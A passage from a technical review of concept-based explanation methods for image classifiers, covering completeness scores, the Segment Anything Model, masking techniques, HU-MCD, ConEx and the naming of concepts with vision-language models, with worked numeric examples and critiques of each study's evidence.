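They also use η to decide how many concepts to report. To reach η = 0.5, MCD needed 4.8 concepts per class on average, while PCA needed 147 single directions. Each MCD concept contains 44 directions, however, so 4.8 concepts amount to about 210 directions, more than PCA used. MCD mainly shortens the list by bundling directions together, and a person still has to grasp each bundle from a few prototypes. The bundles are far from arbitrary, since 210 random directions would cover only about 10% of the squared length. But a high η with few concepts does not guarantee a good explanation, because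 a single concept that filled the whole feature space would score perfectly. When Vielhaben and colleagues replaced sparse subspace clustering with k-means, they needed only 2.7 concepts, but these were broad and hard to tell apart.

The score also depends heavily on the network. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", η was 0.89 for an older version of ResNet-50 and 0.49 for a version trained with a newer procedure. Across the test classes, even 30 concepts covered less of the newer network than three covered of the older one. So a low score may mean the network uses a richer set of features, and scores from different networks are hard to compare. For HU-MCD, which uses the same formula, Grobrügge and colleagues report values from 0.65 for airliners (11 clusters) to 0.79 for police vans (20 clusters).

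Another weakness of η is that it depends only on the weights, not on which feature vectors actually occur. In the example, the residual has less than 3% of the squared length of w but supplies 10% of the logit. For the feature vector (0, 0, 0, 20), it would supply the entire logit, and η would still be 0.97.

### Completeness as accuracy

An earlier definition does take the images into account. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how well the network could classify images if it knew only their concept scores. They compute how closely each location matches each concept and set weak matches to zero. They then train a small network, g, to turn these scores back into feature vectors, which the remaining layers of the original classifier process as usual. Completeness is

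(accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

One of their classifiers recognised 50 kinds of animals with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 2%. If the concept scores allowed an accuracy of 79%, completeness would be (79 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 0.875.

Under this definition, a set of concepts can be useless if just one is missing. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model whose answer depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts is present. Someone who knows all the concepts but one can only guess, so completeness is 0, and it rises to 1 when the last concept is added. To divide the completeness score among the concepts, they use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each concept adds over all possible orders of adding them. With five concepts in this example, each would get 0.2. These values add up to the completeness score, whereas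 MCD's relevances add up to the logit for a particular image.

Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that make completeness high, while encouraging each concept to match a consistent set of image patches and to differ from the others. They tested this on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Eight graduate students looked at the patches for each method's five concepts and named the shapes they saw. The students identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, but on average 3.9 with PCA and 3.0 with a version of ACE. In real photographs, the relevant concepts aren't known in advance, so it is harder to know whether high completeness leads to the right ones.

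Unlike η, the accuracy-based score works at any layer, but it is less closely tied to the network's behaviour. Yeh and colleagues compare the predictions with the true labels, so concepts that lead to the right label raise the score even where the original network was wrong. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest logit, so a logit can change a great deal without affecting the score. The score also depends on how well g has been trained.

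### When the sum stops being exact

Kůr and colleagues explain more generally when concept contributions add up. For MCD's sum to be exact, the parts must rebuild the feature vector perfectly, and every later step must be linear, apart from a constant. The residual ensures perfect reconstruction for any choice of concepts, so even a random division of feature space into subspaces would give contributions that add up to the logit. Kůr and colleagues accordingly say that their guarantees do not cover what the concepts mean.

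Kumar and Ahuja leave out the residual when they test MCD because it has no clear meaning, so the sum is only approximate. Kůr and colleagues prove that the typical error in the logit is at most |w| times the typical error in the rebuilt feature vectors. In the worked example, the residual has length 2 and |w| is about 3.04, so leaving it out can cause an error of at most 6.1, and the actual error is 1.

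The limit was similarly loose in their experiments on ResNet-50, which tested PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder. The actual error just before the final layer was about a quarter of the limit. Most of the information missing from the concepts lay in directions that have little effect on the class scores. They also retrained the step from concepts to class scores, much as Yeh and colleagues train g, but this reduced the error by at most about 9%. So most of the remaining error seems to come from information lost in the concepts, at least as far as this retraining could show.

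The second condition fails at earlier layers. Suppose the rest of the network adds the strengths of two concepts, subtracts 3 and replaces negative results with 0. If both concepts have strength 2, the output is 1. Either concept alone gives 0, so adding each one separately to an empty image gives a total contribution of 0. Removing either from the full image lowers the output by 1, which gives a total contribution of 2. Neither total matches the output of 1. In a linear layer the two calculations always agree, and both give MCD's relevance. Kůr and colleagues also derive a limit on the error for non-linear cases, but in their tests it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it gives little assurance in practice.

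MCD's exact sum therefore applies to logits computed by a final linear layer, with or without pooling before it. This covers ResNets, Inception networks and some transformers, such as Swin. Vielhaben and colleagues exclude transformers that base their prediction on a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the whole image. The sum also doesn't apply to probabilities, because they are not a linear function of the logits. To explain earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the later ones with a linear model, which Grobrügge and colleagues still list as future work for HU-MCD. Activation maps don't have these restrictions, since they only require splitting the feature vectors.

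MCD's maps also have low resolution because, like ICE, it enlarges them from the coarse grid of the feature map. Grobrügge and colleagues object that the resulting regions are ambiguous and block-like and often don't follow the outlines of objects or their parts. Participants in their study also had trouble telling MCD's concepts apart. An exact sum doesn't help with either problem, because it concerns only the size of each contribution, not how the concept looks to a person.

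## What changes when a segmentation model draws the regions?

A segmentation model can give a concept a clean outline, so that a wheel concept shows wheels instead of a blurred patch of wheel, door and road. HU-MCD takes its outlines from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), and its subspaces and relevance scores from MCD. But the classifier again has to process one piece of a photograph at a time, and a convolutional network can't simply skip the missing pixels. ICE and MCD avoided this problem by running whole photographs through the network.

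### How SAM outlines objects and parts

The superpixel algorithms behind ACE group pixels by colour, whereas SAM learned from examples what people would outline. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) trained it to respond to a prompt, usually a point or a box, with a mask of a plausible object there. A point on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, and a model that returned only one mask would tend to average the valid answers into a bad one. SAM therefore returns three masks per prompt, often a whole, a part and a subpart, and estimates the quality of each. During training, only the best of the three counted towards the error.

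SAM processes a photograph once with a large transformer. A much smaller network then turns each prompt, such as a point on the photograph, into masks in about 50 milliseconds. This is fast enough to prompt SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points and collect masks for everything in the photograph. A filtering step removes duplicates, masks with a low quality estimate and masks whose outline changes too much when the cut-off between mask and background shifts slightly.

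No existing collection of masks was large enough to train SAM, so Mintun and colleagues built one with SAM's help. Professional annotators first outlined 4.3 million regions in 120,000 photographs by clicking on objects and correcting SAM's suggestions. As the researchers retrained SAM on the new masks, the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. Next, SAM filled in the obvious objects and the annotators added 5.9 million masks for less prominent ones. Finally, SAM produced 1.1 billion masks for 11 million photographs without annotators, about 100 per photograph.

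The annotators' instructions help to explain why these masks suit concept explanations. Mintun and colleagues suggested outlining things that the annotators could name or describe, but did not record the names. SAM thus learned the outlines of nameable things without learning what to call them. (A later version, *SAM 3*, accepts phrases as prompts.)

Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the interpretable segments to SAM's training on human-annotated masks, but the annotators influenced the standard version of SAM only indirectly. It was trained only on automatic masks, which were produced by earlier versions that had learned from the annotators' masks. Adding the manual masks to its training barely improved it. The automatic masks are still very good. When professionals corrected about 50,000 of them, 94% had an overlap of more than 90% with the corrected version (the shared area divided by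 the total area). Earlier work had put the agreement between human annotators at 85 to 91%.

Mintun and colleagues tested SAM on a benchmark of outlines that people had drawn, though they did not compare it with superpixels as such. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, SAM scored 0.77 without training on the benchmark. An older algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels scored 0.61, and a 2022 network trained on the benchmark scored 0.84. SAM can miss fine structures and sometimes adds small disconnected pieces.

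### Explain Any Concept: sharing credit within one photograph

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used SAM to explain single predictions. Its method, EAC, uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a prediction among the segments of a photograph, just as Yeh and colleagues used them to divide completeness among concepts. The payoff to be divided is the probability that the classifier assigns to its original answer when only some of the segments are visible.

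Suppose a photograph of a dog has two segments, the head and the body. The head alone gives a probability of 0.6 for "dog", the body alone gives 0.3, both together give 0.8, and hiding both gives 0. Revealing the head adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. Revealing the body adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25, and the two values add up to 0.8, the probability with both segments visible.

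Twenty segments can be combined in more than a million ways, so EAC samples combinations at random. Even then, explaining one photograph with the original classifier took more than 24 hours. Sun and colleagues therefore train a surrogate for each photograph. Its input is a list of ones and zeros that records which segments are visible. A small linear network turns this list into a feature vector, and a copy of the classifier's final layer turns the vector into class probabilities. The classifier only has to process enough masked versions of the photograph to train the surrogate. Using the surrogate cut the time to about four minutes.

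EAC's performance depends heavily on the copied layer. Sun and colleagues revealed segments in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability, where a higher score is better. On ImageNet, EAC scored 81.8 with the copied layer and 50.4 when the surrogate had to learn that layer itself. However, an ordinary linear surrogate scored 78.1 and took only 36 seconds. EAC's lead over the linear surrogate was larger on COCO, another photograph collection, where EAC scored 87.1 and the linear surrogate 74.9.

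In the main ImageNet comparison, EAC scored 83.4, LIME 76.6 and DeepLIFT 75.2. LIME fits a linear surrogate to superpixels, and DeepLIFT is a gradient-based method. Sun and colleagues name DeepLIFT as the runner-up, although LIME scored higher. Six graduate students also judged explanations of 200 photographs. For each photograph, three of them chose the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two of the three agreed on 184 photographs, and they favoured EAC for 137 of these. This shows that the students preferred EAC's explanations, but not that they understood the classifier any better.

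EAC does not find concepts in the sense of patterns shared across a dataset. It may find that a wheel matters in one photograph of a van and another wheel matters in the next, but it never compares the two wheels' feature vectors, so it does not link them. The surrogate is also valid for only one photograph. To learn what the classifier relies on for vans in general, someone would have to compare many explanations by eye, as with saliency maps. Grobrügge and colleagues make the same distinction, so their claim to be the first to extract concepts automatically with SAM is right only for concepts that span many images.

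*Beyond Pixels* (2024), which uses regions from a segmentation model in LIME, says that EAC cannot explain arbitrary models. Sun and colleagues describe EAC as independent of the model, but it needs the weights of the final layer, so it works for many architectures but not for a model that only returns predictions. In a test on 50 photographs with a ResNet, EAC did better than the LIME variant on some measures.

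### Why hiding pixels is difficult

Shapley values add up to the difference between the payoff for the full image and the payoff with everything hidden, so their reliability depends on how the image is hidden. *LCE* (2024), which applies a similar approach to ultrasound images, describes a classifier that diagnosed an entirely black image as benign with 96% probability. Benign tumours look much like black blocks in such images. If the classifier gave a real scan a 99% probability of being benign, the Shapley values of all the segments would add up to only three percentage points, however much the classifier relied on those segments.

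Photographs have the same problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the wrong predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Other fill colours don't solve the problem. When they computed LIME explanations with eight different colours, the explanations agreed with each other hardly more than random ones did.

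The outline of the hidden area can also reveal its content. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a pair of sunglasses covered by a black mask of exactly the same shape. The mask hides the sunglasses but still looks like sunglasses. The mask's colour can also mislead the network, which often misclassified the prairie grouse as a black grouse under black masks.

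Inpainting replaces the hidden area with plausible content instead of a flat colour. But Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if the mask covers a dog's snout, a good generative model may paint the snout back in. The problem would probably be worse for a concept method that shows the network only a tyre, because the generative model might paint a car around the tyre, and the feature vector would then describe a car that was not in the segment.

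Vision transformers largely avoid these problems because they divide an image into patches and can process any subset of them, whereas a convolutional filter needs a number at every position. Jain and colleagues reduced the bias in a ResNet by retraining it on images with missing patches, but the retrained network is different from the one someone wanted to explain.

### Carrying the mask through the network

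Layer masking, the method of Balasubramanian and Feizi, gets a convolutional network to ignore hidden pixels without retraining. It sends a mask through the network alongside the image, with a 1 at every visible location and a 0 at every hidden one. At each convolution it does the following:

1. It sets all hidden values to zero.
2. It fills a border around the visible region with the average of the neighbouring visible values, working outwards until the border is as wide as the filter.
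3. It applies the filter as usual.
4. It updates the mask, keeping every location where the filter covered at least one visible value.

The border prevents a sharp edge between the region and the zeros. The last step keeps the region from shrinking at every layer until nothing remains. Where a ResNet shortcut adds a layer's input to its output, the method keeps only the locations visible in both, which stops the mask from spreading. The final pooling step averages over only the visible locations, so a small region does not get a tiny feature vector.

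Balasubramanian and Feizi hid random squares covering up to half of each photograph, and ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% correctly. Averaged over all the amounts hidden, accuracy was 0.58 with layer masking, 0.24 with grey and 0.18 with black. Layer masking's advantage was smaller when they hid superpixels instead of squares (0.54 against 0.42 for grey), probably because scattered squares look like a crossword. HU-MCD's irregular segments are more like superpixels than squares.

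They also tested whether the mask's outline still leaks information. They hid the main object with a mask of its exact shape, then cut the mask into quarters and moved these to opposite corners, which covers as much of the image but removes the object's outline. On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the rearranged one, so the network benefited least from the mask's shape.

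### HU-MCD, followed through one tyre

HU-MCD starts with 400 random training photographs of a class, such as police vans. SAM outlines everything in each photograph, and HU-MCD keeps the finest division available, using only masks that cover at least 1% of the image. At ResNet-50's usual input size, 1% is about 500 pixels (22 by 22), which would exclude a wheel nut but not a tyre of 1,500 pixels.

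The tyre then goes through the network with layer masking, but Grobrügge and colleagues make one change. They leave the first convolution unmasked, because the border would erase the tyre's outline. Suppose a row of pixels crosses from the dark tyre to the light bodywork, with brightness values of 1, 1, 9, 9, and only the first two belong to the tyre. The options are:

| Method | Values at the first convolution | Step at the boundary |
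|---|---|---|
| Grey fill | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 4, from the fill colour |
| Original layer masking | 1, 1, 1, 1 | none |
| HU-MCD | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 8, as in the photograph |

With the original method, the tyre blends into a uniform dark area, so the network gets no information about its round shape. HU-MCD starts masking after the first layer, so that layer's 7-by-7 filters also cover a strip of bodywork and road about three pixels wide and can respond to the tyre's real edge.

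This works less well for backgrounds. If the segment is the sky around an airliner, the same strip contains the airliner's silhouette, and the "sky" vector would partly represent an airliner. HU-MCD therefore shrinks any mask that covers more than 25% of the image by the width of the filter, which moves its edge away from the object. Because the rule depends only on size, it also removes the outline of a ship that fills a third of the image, and it leaves the wing's edge in a small patch of sky beside a wing. Grobrügge and colleagues call the solution pragmatic and "not flawless".

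Suppose the tyre occupies two locations in the final grid of a toy network with four channels. If the feature vectors there are (1, 3, 2, 0) and (1, 5, 4, 2), their average is (1, 4, 3, 1). HU-MCD computes this average for every segment and groups the resulting vectors with sparse subspace clustering. Ideally, most tyres end up in the same cluster. Clusters with more than 50 segments count as concepts.

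The number of clusters equals the average number of segments per photograph. Grobrügge and colleagues prefer this to a fixed number such as ACE's 25, but it is also a rule of thumb. Before any outliers are removed, the average cluster has about as many segments as there are photographs, which makes sense if each kind of thing appears about once per photograph. A van with several windows, or one on a busy street, raises the number of clusters without necessarily adding a new kind of pattern. The number of clusters also depends on the 1% threshold.

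PCA then turns each cluster into a subspace, as in MCD. Suppose the tyre cluster gives the concept B from the previous section, the direction (0, 1, 1, 0), and another cluster gives A, all mixtures of channels 1 and 2. With the same class weights as before, (2, 2, 1, 0.5), the tyre's vector splits as follows:

| | Part of the vector | Activation (length) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.4 | 4 |
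| B | (0, 3, 3, 0) | 4.2 | 9 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | (1, 4, 3, 1) | | 13.5 |

HU-MCD assigns the tyre segment to concept B because B has the highest activation. Doing this for every segment divides a photograph into concept regions with clean outlines. Each concept's prototypes are the segments with the highest activations for that concept.

The 13.5 is the logit (without bias) for the tyre alone, not for the whole photograph. Grobrügge and colleagues write that the relevances add up to the full logit, which is true for any single run through the network, including a run on the whole photograph. But HU-MCD runs each segment separately, and because the network's layers are not linear, the segments' scores don't generally combine into the photograph's logit. MCD's exact sum therefore doesn't carry over to the segment maps that make HU-MCD easier to read. To rank the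 concepts in a photograph, Grobrügge and colleagues average the relevance over each concept's segments, so four tyres count for no more than one.

### The concepts it finds

HU-MCD's concepts include whole objects, parts of objects and surroundings. One concept for the class "tailed frog" shows human hands, presumably because people often hold these small frogs for the camera. Grobrügge and colleagues present it as a sign of a spurious correlation, meaning that the network may have learned to associate hands with frogs. The cluster alone shows only that SAM outlined many hands and that the network represents them similarly. The researchers give no figure for the concept's relevance, which is needed to tell whether hands raise the frog logit.

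The supplement by Grobrügge and colleagues lists the number of clusters and the completeness η for all ten classes:

| Class | Clusters | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Police van | 20 | 0.79 |
| Beach wagon | 19 | 0.73 |
| Siamese cat | 15 | 0.75 |
| Ox | 15 | 0.67 |
| Tailed frog | 14 | 0.68 |
| Golden retriever | 13 | 0.67 |
| Container ship | 13 | 0.67 |
| Hummingbird | 12 | 0.69 |
| Zebra | 12 | 0.69 |
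| Airliner | 11 | 0.65 |

On average, about 14 clusters cover 70% of the squared length. Classes with more clusters tend to score higher (the correlation is about 0.8), as expected, because additional directions can only raise η. So the high score for police vans doesn't necessarily mean that HU-MCD explains them better. The supplement doesn't report how many directions each concept has. If each had 44, as in MCD, 14 concepts would span about 30% of the feature space, and random directions would reach an η of about 0.3. The concepts would still score far better than chance.

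Clustering segments makes it hard to find textures and colours as separate concepts. Like a saliency map, a segment cannot separate a golf ball's dimples from its round shape, so both end up in the same cluster. SAM's finer masks can separate a dog's ear from its head, but not its fur from its colour. A sparse autoencoder avoids this restriction because it can assign several concepts to the same patch. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained one on a vision model's features and found concepts for textures, facial attributes and emotions as well as for objects and backgrounds.

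### Is it SAM or the masking?

HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in a study with human participants and in tests that hide or reveal concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues credit SAM for people's ability to tell HU-MCD's concepts apart. Their experiments cannot confirm this because HU-MCD differs from ACE in its segments, masking, clustering and importance scores, and from MCD in both the regions and the way they pass through the network.

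Grobrügge and colleagues ran only one ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest, and it tested the masking. They kept SAM's segments but replaced layer masking with grey fill, either leaving each segment at its original size and position or cropping and enlarging it as ACE does. Layer masking gave better results in the tests that hide or reveal concepts, which is good evidence that it makes the importance scores more faithful. However, they did not repeat the human study with the grey versions. They also did not compare their modified layer masking with the original, so the benefit of the unmasked first layer and the 25% rule is unknown.

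The two grey versions performed about equally well. Grobrügge and colleagues conclude that size and proportions affect the network, but similar results don't show this. Keeping a segment at its original size preserves its proportions but surrounds it with far more grey if it is small, so the two effects may cancel out.

No experiment replaces SAM with superpixels while keeping everything else in HU-MCD the same. This comparison would be the most direct test of what SAM contributes, ideally with both kinds of masking and with human participants. Clean outlines plausibly make concepts easier to recognise, but some of the improvement may come from better clusters, since layer masking also changes the feature vectors being clustered.

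All the results come from one architecture, ResNet-50, and ten ImageNet classes that are mostly easy to tell apart. Harder classes, such as closely related bird species, may differ only in a marking too small to reach the 1% threshold. Sun and colleagues also saw signs that SAM performs worse in some visual domains other than ordinary photographs, and poor segments lead directly to poor explanations.

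Grobrügge and colleagues acknowledge that errors in segmentation or clustering can produce incoherent concepts, and that these may also arise because similarity in the network differs from similarity as people see it. A cluster that looks incoherent could therefore be a mistake or an accurate reflection of how the network groups things, and HU-MCD has no test to distinguish the two.

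## Where do the names of concepts come from?

SAM gives HU-MCD only the outline of each segment, without identifying what it shows, such as a tyre. The original SAM paper mentions text prompts, but *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) points out that the official code doesn't include them. According to *Grounded SAM* (2024), SAM cannot identify an object from a description on its own.

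The later steps in HU-MCD don't name the concepts either. Each concept is a group of segments, and people choose names like "tyre" and "hands" by looking at the prototypes.

The choice of words affects how specific a concept seems. Choi and Lim describe HU-MCD's concepts with coarse labels such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", while their own sparse autoencoder separates military from commercial aircraft and flying from landing. Some of this difference is in the concepts themselves, because SAM gives both kinds of aircraft similar outlines. But the wording might also contribute, since one person might label a group of segments "airplane" when another would call it "jets".

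There are two ways to connect words with regions. HU-MCD finds the regions first and names them afterward, so it can find features that nobody expected, but each name is a guess. ConEx starts with a list of words and searches the photographs for matching regions. Every concept has a name from the start, but the method can't find anything missing from the list.

### Naming what a network responds to

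A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can name the concepts, so a person doesn't have to. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o to explain the predictions of VGG16, an older convolutional network. For each prediction, an existing method selects the five most relevant channels and finds images that strongly activate each one. GPT-4o receives these images with the active areas highlighted and describes what they have in common. It then explains how that pattern relates to the photograph being classified.

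In a photograph of a cheeseburger, the area highlighted for one channel showed French fries, but GPT-4o described the channel as responding to "wooden cylindrical objects". It explained that fries have a similar shape and often come with cheeseburgers. A simpler explanation is that the channel responds to thin parallel shapes of any material, and that "wooden" describes only the example images. The instructions make such mismatches easy to justify, because GPT-4o may accept a concept if the highlighted area merely looks similar to it or often appears alongside it.

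Twenty-one volunteers rated the explanations for eight photographs. They agreed 78% of the time that the description captured a common pattern in the example images, but only 61% of the time that it identified the highlighted area in the new photograph. These ratings measure how plausible a name looks beside a few selected images, not whether the channel responds whenever the named thing appears.

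Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, ran that test on features from sparse autoencoders. GPT-4.1 saw images that activated a feature and, in most versions, others that did not, and then proposed a name. It then received up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature, and judged from the name whether each one contained the concept. The researchers scored these judgments as predictions of which images activated the feature. They used F1, which combines the proportion of selected images that activated the feature with the proportion of activating images that GPT-4.1 selected. Random guessing gives about 50%.

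The best settings reached 67% for artificial faces, 70% for tissue samples and 71% for satellite images. To check the test, Meissen and colleagues also used directions trained on known facial attributes. For these directions, the correct labels scored 88% and the generated names almost as high. Good names can therefore score well on the test, and the lower scores suggest that many names fit their features only loosely. Some features may have no short description.

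The same experiments raise a problem for methods such as HU-MCD, which illustrate a concept with its strongest examples. In the tissue samples, a feature for weak staining could respond most strongly to empty slides, so a person who saw only those might call the feature "blank". Choosing images from a wider range of activations raised the score from 64% to 70%.

### Borrowing words from CLIP

Another way to name a concept is to find the nearest word in a space that images and text share. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, gives an image and a matching description similar vectors. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao et al., 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features and gave each concept the word whose vector was closest to the concept's direction. This worked poorly for narrow concepts, so *CFM* first adds the directions of any broader concepts that are usually active in the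 same places to the concept's own. For example, adding the direction for "turtle" can help to name a particular kind of turtle.

The resulting names were closer than randomly chosen names to people's one- or two-word descriptions. Random names are a weak baseline, and Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that naming still needs improvement. Their approach also depends on CLIP's shared space for images and text, which an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classes doesn't have.

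Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, connect such a classifier to CLIP by training a small extra network to predict CLIP's vector for an image from the classifier's feature maps. Comparing the predicted vector with CLIP's vector for the word "yellow" gives a score for yellow. The gradients of this score show which channels to combine into a heat map for yellow. CE-FAM then masks the most important of these channels and records how much the class probability changes. This step is necessary because the extra network could use information in the feature maps that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

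In one example, a ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. CE-FAM found that "yellow" counted strongly against the correct class. When Kuroki and Yamasaki masked the yellow regions, the network classified the bird correctly. This result is much better evidence that "yellow" is the right name for the concept than a plausible heat map would be.

CE-FAM did less well on the labelled images in Broden. Kuroki and Yamasaki took the best of four candidate regions and counted it as correct if its accuracy was more than halfway between that of a random region and that of a perfect one. CE-FAM succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with 20% for CLIP-Dissect, which matches words to single channels. For colours, it succeeded in only 11%, compared with 27% for CLIP-Dissect. CE-FAM also inherits CLIP's tendency to miss details next to more prominent things, and a very long list of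 words adds noise from irrelevant concepts.

### ConEx: from words to vectors

Elisha and colleagues first have GPT-4o list visual attributes for each class. For golden retrievers, it proposed floppy ears, a thick tail, a golden or cream coat, a black nose and wavy fur. It also proposed a friendly expression and an athletic build, which would be hard to outline. GroundedSAM, which combines two models, then searches for each attribute in photographs of the class. Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase, and SAM turns the boxes into masks.

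ConEx keeps an attribute if it passes two filters:

- **Occurrence:** GroundedSAM finds the attribute in at least 15% of the photographs of the class.
- **Coverage:** the masks have an average overlap of at least 20% with the object itself. GroundedSAM outlines the object too, using the class name as the phrase.

The paper is unclear about the second filter. The formula combines the masks of all attributes, but the text describes discarding attributes one at a time. If the filter applies to each attribute separately, it would exclude most small parts. For example, a nose of 500 pixels on a dog of 20,000 pixels has an overlap of only 2.5%.

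For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Elisha and colleagues report 3,602 concepts in one place and 4,602 in another, roughly four per class. On average, GroundedSAM found a concept in only 31% of the photographs of its class. Stricter and looser filters both lowered the faithfulness scores.

The next step turns each attribute into a vector. ConEx takes 100 segments that show the attribute and 100 that show other attributes, and computes a feature vector for each. For convolutional networks it uses layer masking, like HU-MCD, but it fills the border around the segment only at the first convolution, which is the one that HU-MCD leaves unmasked. For transformers, it processes the whole photograph and averages the vectors of the patches that overlap the segment. The concept activation vector is the difference between the two averages:

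v = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the mean for segments with the attribute and μ⁻ the mean for the others. TCAV would train a linear classifier here. Elisha and colleagues prefer the difference of means because earlier work found it less sensitive to disturbances in the data.

To check that v matches its concept, they set aside 20% of the segments and compute a score called Vector-Concept Match:

VCM = average of (v · x) / (|v| |x|),

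where x is the feature vector of a held-out segment that shows the concept. Each term is a cosine similarity.

For example, suppose the segments with floppy ears average (4, 1, 2) and the other segments average (1, 1, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (3, 0, −1). A new ear segment with the vector (4, 1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.69 to v, while a non-ear segment with the vector (1, 1, 3) has a similarity of 0, so v separates the two.

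The score doesn't measure this separation because it only includes segments that show the concept. If ConEx used μ⁺ alone as the vector, the ear segment would score a perfect 1 and the other segment 0.72, so the vector would separate them less well but get a higher VCM. On ResNet-50, ConEx scored 0.68, MCD 0.56, ACE 0.53 and ICE 0.49. The comparison with MCD is also awkward because MCD's concepts are subspaces.

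VCM also can't show whether a concept's name is right. GPT-4o's list for the green heron includes yellow legs. If GroundedSAM segmented legs of any colour for this phrase, both the vector and the held-out segments would represent legs in general. They would match well, but the concept would still be named "yellow legs".

For a single photograph, ConEx computes how closely each location matches v and multiplies the result by a relevance map. The relevance map comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the features. ConEx then blacks out each concept's region, uses the relative drop in the class probability as the concept's weight, and adds up the weighted maps. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out regions can mislead a network, but Elisha and colleagues report that using noise, blur or other fillings instead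 changed the differences between methods by less than 2%. ConEx produces these maps only for convolutional networks; for transformers, it explains whole classes but not individual photographs.

Participants in a human study understood ConEx's concepts better than those of ACE and MCD. This result doesn't show that the names are correct, because people can agree on a name that describes the feature badly.

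### Does the mask match the phrase?

ConEx depends on GroundedSAM to find the named concept in an image and to return nothing when it isn't there. On a benchmark of 25 image collections, the *Grounded SAM* paper reports an average precision of 48.7 out of 100. The system did well on elephants (77.9) but much worse on parts of aeroplanes (37.2) and of houses (8.4). The low scores on parts are a concern because the concepts used in explanations are often parts of objects.

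*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) performs the whole task in a single, newer model, which is trained to outline every object in an image that matches a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Deciding whether a bus is present benefits from the context of the whole scene, while outlining it requires local detail, so SAM 3 separates the two tasks. One part of the network estimates the probability that the named object is anywhere in the image, and another scores each candidate region assuming the object is present. The final score is the product of the two, so a region that scores 0.8 ends up with 0.72 if the probability of presence is 0.9, but 0.08 if it is 0.1.

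SAM 3's main training set contains 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. AI models proposed the phrases and masks, and people and other AI models checked them. Some phrases are hard negatives, which name things that are absent from the image but that SAM 3 might wrongly accept. On LVIS, a standard collection of photographs with outlined objects, SAM 3 reached an average precision of 48.8, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system.

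Some phrases have no single correct mask. Carion and colleagues mention "mouse", which could be an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. Their benchmark uses annotations from three experts to allow for several interpretations. A concept explanation usually gives readers only the phrase, so they may picture a different region from the one the vector is based on.

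Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested whether such models reject a wrong name for something they can see. Their benchmark, CAFE, has 2,146 edited images, each with a mask of the edited object, a correct phrase and a misleading one. There are three kinds of edit:

| Edit | Images | Example | Correct phrase | Misleading phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1,111 | A suitcase with a giraffe pattern | suitcase | giraffe |
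| Surroundings | 593 | A teddy bear in the snow | teddy bear | polar bear |
| Material | 442 | A cloud in the shape of an aeroplane | cloud | real airplane |

One AI model wrote the editing instructions and another carried them out. Human annotators removed poor results, and an image stayed in only if at least two of three reviewers approved it. Fewer than 5% of the 48,423 original edits remained, so these images should be fairly reliable.

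The models often accepted the misleading phrase:

| Model | All edits | Surface | Surroundings | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 21.2% | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| SAM 3 with checks by GPT-5.5 | 13.5% | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% |

Nearly all of SAM 3's errors were masks of the edited object itself, although Liang and colleagues required an overlap of only 30% to count a mask as on target. A good mask is therefore little evidence that the phrase is right. With the correct phrases, Grounded SAM 2 located objects almost as well as SAM 3 (60 against 65 out of 100), but it rejected hardly any wrong phrases. SAM 3's high error rate for changed materials may partly reflect the wording, since the shape does suggest an aeroplane and only the word "real" makes the phrase wrong. But for 38% of these images, SAM 3 both accepted the wrong phrase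 and failed to find the object with the correct one.

These figures don't translate directly into an error rate for ConEx. Grounded SAM 2 is a later version of the system that ConEx uses, and Liang and colleagues designed the images to be misleading. GroundedSAM also returned no mask for most combinations of photograph and attribute in ConEx. Still, GPT-4o's attributes are by design plausible for the class, and CAFE shows that plausible but wrong phrases are hard for these models to reject.

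### Features missing from the list

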